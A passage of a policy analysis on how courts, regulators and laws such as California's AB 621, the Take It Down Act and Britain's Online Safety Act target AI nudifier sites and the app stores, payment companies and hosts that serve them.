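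The suit might also show how much of the trade depends on one supplier, because her lawyers allege that several other undressing sites use ClothOff's API. But the lawyers first have to deliver the lawsuit to defendants who are hard to find. According to TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight*, this had proved difficult by January 2026, and ClothOff still worked on the web and through a Telegram bot. There seems to have been no public ruling on her claims since then.

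### Regulators outside the United States

Other countries' regulators have used powers they already had. In October 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind ClothOff to stop processing Italian users' data. In November the British regulator Ofcom fined Itai Tech, a company San Francisco has sued, £50,000 because its undressing site did not check users' ages, and £5,000 for failing to answer a request for information. The fine for missing age checks would not have stopped the company from selling fake nudes to adults.

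Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, warned a British company in September 2025 that its undressing services were breaking Australian rules on child abuse material. The company had withdrawn from Australia by late November. Indicator's *Exposing nudifier and undress apps* reports that the government had meanwhile begun moving towards a general ban on such tools.

Like some of the closures in California, the Australian withdrawal left the service open to customers elsewhere. Blocking a country's users should still protect many of the women who live there, because buyers often know the woman in the photo, so most of them probably live in the same country as her.

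### How the two sets of cases compare

Owners of undressing sites are harder to identify than stalkerware makers. Fleming appeared in his own advertisements and Zuckerman was the public head of his company, while San Francisco needed about seven months to identify some of its defendants. Victims often can't tell which tool made an image. In June 2026, parents and their daughters sued a Pennsylvania school and several AI companies over fakes of at least 59 girls, and Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* reports that they could not name the companies. Public investigators are better placed than victims to identify owners because they can start with the site instead of the image.

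Jurisdiction has limited the campaigns against both stalkerware and AI undressing tools. Briver, one of the two defendants that settled San Francisco's suit, is American, while the three that the city expected to ignore the suit are registered in Britain or Estonia. Similarly, authorities acted against Americans in stalkerware cases but not against 1Byte.

Intent should be easier to prove against a dedicated undressing site than against a stalkerware maker. Fleming's prosecutors needed his videos and an undercover agent because a monitoring app can have lawful uses. By contrast, one of the defendants in San Francisco's lawsuit advertised its site as a way to get a woman's nude pictures without having to date her. Cases against general-purpose tools are harder, and the tools' owners can afford to fight them. Klasfeld (2026) reports in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* that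 xAI has challenged Minnesota's ban with the support of the US Justice Department.

An undressing site can probably also return faster than a stalkerware company, because it needs only a new domain and a copy of its software. A new stalkerware brand has to persuade customers to install its app on another person's phone. Nobody has published a count of how many of the sites San Francisco closed have come back.

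### When operators ignore a judgment

Foreign operators can ignore an American judgment if they have no property in the United States and never travel there. San Francisco's expected default judgments may therefore bring in no money. The same would probably be true of a judgment against ClothOff's owners or a win for Meta in its suit against the Hong Kong company behind CrushAI.

But a judgment can still help in dealing with the companies that serve the operator. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford University, told Fortune that San Francisco could win by default and then seek orders affecting domain registrars, web hosts and payment processors. Those companies would no longer have to decide for themselves whether the site was illegal, or worry as much that its owner would sue them for closing the account.

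San Francisco says that certain registrars, and the registries that manage whole groups of domain names, were willing to help take sites down during its investigation, even without a judgment. A judgment should matter more for companies that refuse. But American court orders normally bind only the defendant and those who knowingly act together with it, so a host or registrar may argue that an order doesn't cover it. The New Jersey girl's lawyers seem to have anticipated this problem. According to India Weekly, they included Telegram as a nominal defendant, which usually means a party that the plaintiff doesn't accuse of wrongdoing but may need the court's order to cover.

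Prosecutors can also seize domains before charging anyone. In September 2026 the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced that it had seized the domains of 12 sites selling fake sexual images of about 1,200 people (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). These sites sold finished images, mostly of public figures, but a court could use the same method against a tool for making them if the law prohibited the tool. The investigation began with one woman's complaint, according to *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026). The district attorney, Alvin Bragg, acknowledged that many more sites were still running and said he was interested in the companies that host them.

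A seizure cuts off every visitor who uses the old address, including those with a bookmark, whereas delisting affects only those who arrive through search. In the earlier model, *s* is therefore 1 for a seizure, so the site loses 10 percent of its customers even if 90 percent find its new domain. The operator can limit the loss by emailing existing customers the new address.

Courts could make this harder by writing orders that also cover an operator's new domains, payment accounts and hosting, once investigators show that the same people are behind them. The city or prosecutor would have to keep looking for replacements, as the software company did when it pursued each new merchant account in the spam trade. Because a defendant who doesn't appear can't correct mistakes, the court should still require evidence that each new site belongs to the operator, and let site owners challenge a closure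 quickly.

San Francisco is already pressuring intermediaries directly. In July 2026 it sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Both companies have their headquarters in California, unlike most of the operators the city has sued.

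## Legal duties on the companies that carry the tools

San Francisco sent Apple and Google letters threatening penalties over other companies' apps. The companies that carried stalkerware mostly dropped it by choice, or after a journalist asked about it. Google wrote its own rules for its app store and advertisements, and PayPal closed HelloSpy's accounts under its own terms. The FTC, New York's attorney general and federal prosecutors brought their stalkerware cases against the makers, so none made an app store, payment company or web host liable.

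Companies often enforced these voluntary rules badly and faced few consequences beyond some bad press. Some newer laws could make it expensive to keep serving an undressing tool.

### The attorneys general's letters

US officials began with requests to companies. In August 2025, attorneys general from 47 states and territories wrote to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo about search, and to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Apple and Google about payments. The National Association of Attorneys General announced the letters in *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms* (2025).

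In both letters, the attorneys general asked the companies to describe what they were already doing about fake intimate images and the tools that make them, and to commit to doing more. In the search letter, the State Attorneys General (2025) pointed out that search engines already steer people away from bomb-making instructions and show helplines to people who search for ways to kill themselves. They wanted warnings and redirection for searches about undressing tools too. In the payment letter, the State Attorneys General (2025) asked companies to look for sellers as well as act on reports. Some would have been easy to find, because sellers were displaying the payment companies' logos on their websites.

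Neither letter accused a company of breaking the law, set a deadline or mentioned a penalty. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* (2025) describes the aim as opening lines of communication. Microsoft declined to comment on the search letter, according to the Missoula Current. None of the companies seems to have published an answer, though they may have replied privately.

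The search letter had no obvious quick effect. Three months later, undressing sites still filled most of the first page on Google and Bing for one of the phrases Internet Matters tested. In May 2026, a coalition of 55 civil-society groups urged the attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google over their app stores (EPIC, 2026).

### California's AB 621

California already let people sue those who made and shared fake sexual images of them. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, extends this liability to businesses that help.

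The law defines a "deepfake pornography service" as a website, app or other service whose primary purpose is to create realistic fake sexual images of people. It treats the operator as having made and disclosed the images, and presumes the operator knew that the person shown had not consented, unless the operator produces that person's express written consent. Banning nonconsensual use in the terms of service is no defence, so it would not protect the ten sites in Gibson and colleagues' study that did this.

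Any other business is liable if it "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" the making and sharing of such images. It can be hard to prove what a large company knew about one of its customers, so the law also provides a procedure based on notice:

1. A person shown in an image, or a public prosecutor, sends the business evidence that it is helping to keep an illegal deepfake pornography service running.
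2. The notice names the service, describes what the business does for it and gives the sender's contact details. If the business prominently displays an email address or reporting process for customers, the sender has to use that.
3. The business has 30 days to stop serving it. A court can allow more time for a police investigation.
4. If the business misses the deadline, a court will presume that it knowingly or recklessly helped.

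A report by a research group doesn't start the 30 days, though a prosecutor could still use it as evidence of what a company knew.

A public prosecutor can seek $25,000 for each violation, or $50,000 if the business acted with malice, without proving that anyone suffered harm. The person shown in the images can claim the defendant's profits from them, plus either her own losses or a fixed sum of $1,500 to $50,000 for each work. The maximum fixed sum rises to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. A court can also award punitive damages and legal fees.

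These penalties could easily exceed what an intermediary earns. An app store that took 30 percent of 1,000 purchases at $10 each would make $3,000. The law doesn't define a single violation, but if each sale counted as one, the store could owe $25 million. Even if all the sales counted as one violation, the penalty would be about eight times the store's commission.

AB 621 is much weaker against companies that serve general-purpose tools. Its notice procedure applies only to tools whose primary purpose is making sexual images, which may exclude a face-swap app or a chatbot. Otherwise, a prosecutor would have to prove that the company knowingly or recklessly helped someone to make or share a fake. The law also defines disclosing an image as making it available to the public, so it may not cover a customer who makes a fake and keeps it on his phone.

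Thirty days is also a long deadline when an operator can replace a domain in minutes, and a company may insist on a new notice for the new one. The deadline should work better for payment accounts if banks and processors make new sellers wait for approval.

### San Francisco's letters to Apple and Google

Chiu sent the letters on 16 July 2026. They covered eight apps in the App Store and five on Google Play. TechSpot reports that he told Apple and Google to remove the apps, stop processing payments for their developers and introduce regular reviews to keep replacements out. The companies had 28 days to explain how they would comply.

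Chiu argued that Apple and Google were aiding and abetting the sale of illegal images by hosting the apps, handling their payments and taking a commission. InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026) reports that, according to Chiu's letters, both companies had been on notice about the payments for almost a year. Chiu probably meant the attorneys general's letter about payments, which went to both companies. But that letter named no apps and came before AB 621 took effect, so it could not have started the 30-day period.

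The apps Chiu chose would be a difficult test of the law because they advertised themselves broadly as face-swapping tools, but some of their publicity would help his case. 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps* quotes a *Wired* report that one app's website offered more than a dozen image styles, many illustrated with sexualised pictures of women. Another promised "free and uncensored" videos. The stores could answer that most customers swap faces for fun, and Chiu would probably need the developers' records to show otherwise.

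Google said it had deleted all five of the apps in its store, according to MacRumors' *Apple and Google Hit With Demand to Pull AI 'Nudify' Apps* (2026). Apple had removed three of the eight in its store and was closing their developers' accounts. It had told four other developers to fix violations or risk removal, and its statement didn't account for the eighth app. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) listed ten of the 13 apps as still available, but that figure left out Google's deletions. If Google's reply was accurate, no more than five remained.

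The companies had also removed apps earlier in the year, after the Tech Transparency Project reported them without any legal threat.

| Who reported the apps | Removed by Apple | Removed by Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Transparency Project, January | 28 of 47 | 31 of 55 | 58% |
| Tech Transparency Project, April | 15 of 18 | 7 of 20 | 58% |
| San Francisco, July | 3 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 62% |

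At first, therefore, the threat of penalties made little visible difference to the share of apps the stores removed. But the July figures cover only 13 listings, and Apple may have removed more once its warnings expired. Chiu also asked for more than the researchers had, and regular reviews could matter more than removing a few apps.

The deadline was 13 August. It is unclear whether the companies' answers satisfied the city or what the city did next about the 13 apps. The Tech Transparency Project still found 135 apps in October, so any new reviews had missed many. Apple then tightened its rules. In *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, Tsai (2026) doubts that stronger wording will stop developers who change an app after approval.

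### Immunity for other people's content

Apple and Google could also defend themselves with Section 230, which generally prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of other people's content. Courts have often applied it to app stores, according to Malwarebytes. California's AB 621 expressly excludes anything Section 230 protects, so a company could accept that the law is valid and still argue that it doesn't apply.

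Chiu emphasises payments to try to avoid this defence. A store that takes a customer's money and keeps a share does more than display a developer's app. In 2022, in lawsuits over casino-style apps, a federal judge in California ruled that Section 230 protected Apple and Google from claims about offering and promoting the apps, but not from claims about processing payments for virtual chips. The ruling helps Chiu's argument, though other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's decision.

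AB 621's notice procedure applies only to services that enable a tool's "ongoing operation". The table gives a rough reading of how this condition and Section 230 would affect different companies. Courts could read either law differently.

| Company | Does it keep the tool operating? | How much would Section 230 help it? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment company | Yes | Probably little, because it isn't publishing anything |
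| App store | Yes | A good deal for listing an app, less for taking payment |
| Web host | Yes | Possibly a good deal |
| Search engine | Doubtful, since the tool works without it | Probably a good deal |
| Directory | Doubtful, for the same reason | Little for articles its owner wrote |

AB 621 is therefore better suited to pursuing payment companies than search engines, which bring undressing sites many of their new customers. Directory owners are more exposed in theory, because they write the recommendations themselves and often earn commission. A prosecutor could argue that they knowingly help the tools, but would first have to find the owners. AB 621 separately exempts internet providers that merely carry traffic.

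A chatbot's owner, like the operator of an undressing site, should get less protection from Section 230. Sherman reports that Virginia and Oregon have sued SpaceX over its handling of sexualised images on Grok. Those suits could clarify a chatbot owner's responsibilities, but they may do little to clarify those of a store that only lists the chatbot.

### The Take It Down Act

Since May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images posted without the consent of the person shown. According to a summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a platform must explain clearly how to request removal. After a valid request, it has 48 hours to take down the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The FTC can act against a platform that fails to do so.

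Suppose a boy uses an undressing site to make ten fake nudes of a classmate and posts one on a social network. If she reports it, the network has to remove it within 48 hours. The other nine are still on his phone, and the site has kept his money and can make more fakes. If he posts a second one, she has to find and report that too, because it isn't an identical copy of the first.

The undressing site and the bank that handles its payments can both comply with the Act without changing anything, because the site sends images privately to customers and neither company has a public post to remove. Quick removal may make the tools slightly less attractive to people who want to humiliate someone in public, but a picture can spread through a whole school in much less than 48 hours.

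### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires search engines and platforms where users post content to assess the risk of illegal content on their services and take proportionate measures against it, whether or not a victim has reported any. Platforms also have to remove illegal content quickly once they know about it, while search engines have to reduce the risk that users will come across it. The Act treats sharing intimate images without consent as a priority offence. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

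Like the Take It Down Act, these duties were written mainly for content, so they clearly cover a fake nude but less clearly a link to an undressing tool. The new offence in England and Wales of offering to supply such a tool may help. If an undressing site's sales page amounts to that offence, it could be illegal content, and a search engine would have to deal with it, at least once it knew about the page. A news report about the same site would not be illegal, so the search engine could leave it in the results.

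App stores and payment companies don't have the same duties under the Act. But if a service seriously breaks the rules, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies, advertising services and search engines to stop dealing with it, and app stores or internet providers to block access to it. If an undressing site ignored a fine over age checks, for example, Ofcom could seek several of these orders at once, which would make it much harder for the operator to replace each supplier in turn.

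### Overblocking

A company that fears a penalty may drop lawful businesses too. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that prosecutors and consumer lawyers supported AB 621, while California Civil Liberties Advocacy objected over free speech, platform liability and the scope of enforcement.

The penalties encourage companies to drop a customer when in doubt. Suppose a web host receives a notice about a customer who pays $20 a month. The host may owe $25,000 if it wrongly keeps the customer, but it loses only $20 a month if it wrongly drops them. AB 621 has no procedure that lets the accused service respond before the host cuts it off. A small host will probably not spend hours finding out whether the people in the images consented. Lawful adult businesses already lose payment services for similar reasons.

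The law does limit this risk. A notice must contain enough evidence to show that the service breaks the law, and a general editor with a few abusive users shouldn't meet the definition. AB 621 also exempts material of legitimate public concern, newsworthy work and constitutionally protected commentary. These limits should protect a careful company in court, but they won't help a business whose host would rather drop it than argue. California could reduce the problem by requiring intermediaries to tell the customer about a notice and consider a reply within the 30 days. An operator with written consent could then send it as evidence, which most undressing sites couldn't do.

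### The incentive not to look

If liability depends on knowledge, a company may be safer knowing less. Chiu's next letter, sent to Meta in September 2026, illustrates this difficulty. In *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Chiu (2026) relied on a federal duty to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, and on California's Unfair Competition Law. The letter does not mention AB 621, so he didn't need to show that any advertised app's primary purpose was sexual.

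The federal duty begins once a company has actual knowledge of the material. Meta says it reviews every advertisement before it runs, and Chiu asked whether those reviews had given it that knowledge. The Tech Transparency Project had reported 129 live advertisements to Meta, which took at least a week to review them. Meta replied that 73 advertisements did not break its rules. In some cases it removed one advertisement but cleared an identical one.

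A platform that reviewed nothing would be harder to accuse under this law, although it would probably carry more abuse. Chiu tried to address this by asking Meta for better detection before advertisements run, measures against repeat offenders, and regular evaluations with public results. He gave the company 28 days to reply. The reporting duty doesn't require a company to search for material, so he may have to rely on Meta's wish to avoid a lawsuit.

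Under AB 621, a company can't ignore a valid notice, and one that deliberately avoids learning about an obvious risk may count as reckless. But a company can save money by waiting for notices. For each notice, a victim or prosecutor has to find the tool, work out which companies serve it and assemble the evidence.

The British duty to assess risks puts more of this work on the companies. An American law could similarly require large app stores, search engines and payment companies to test regularly for undressing tools, and protect those that act promptly on what they find. Without that protection, lawyers might advise a company against testing, because the results could become evidence against the company.

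Congress may have a chance to write such a law. AppleInsider's *Senators turn up the pressure on Apple* (2026) reports that US lawmakers warned Apple and other companies in November to crack down on these apps or face action. Sherman also wants state attorneys general to act, and points to the $17 billion settlement a group of them won from Meta in August. That case concerned social media addiction, so it sets no precedent for app-store liability, but it shows that states can threaten even the largest companies with losses far greater than their income from undressing apps.
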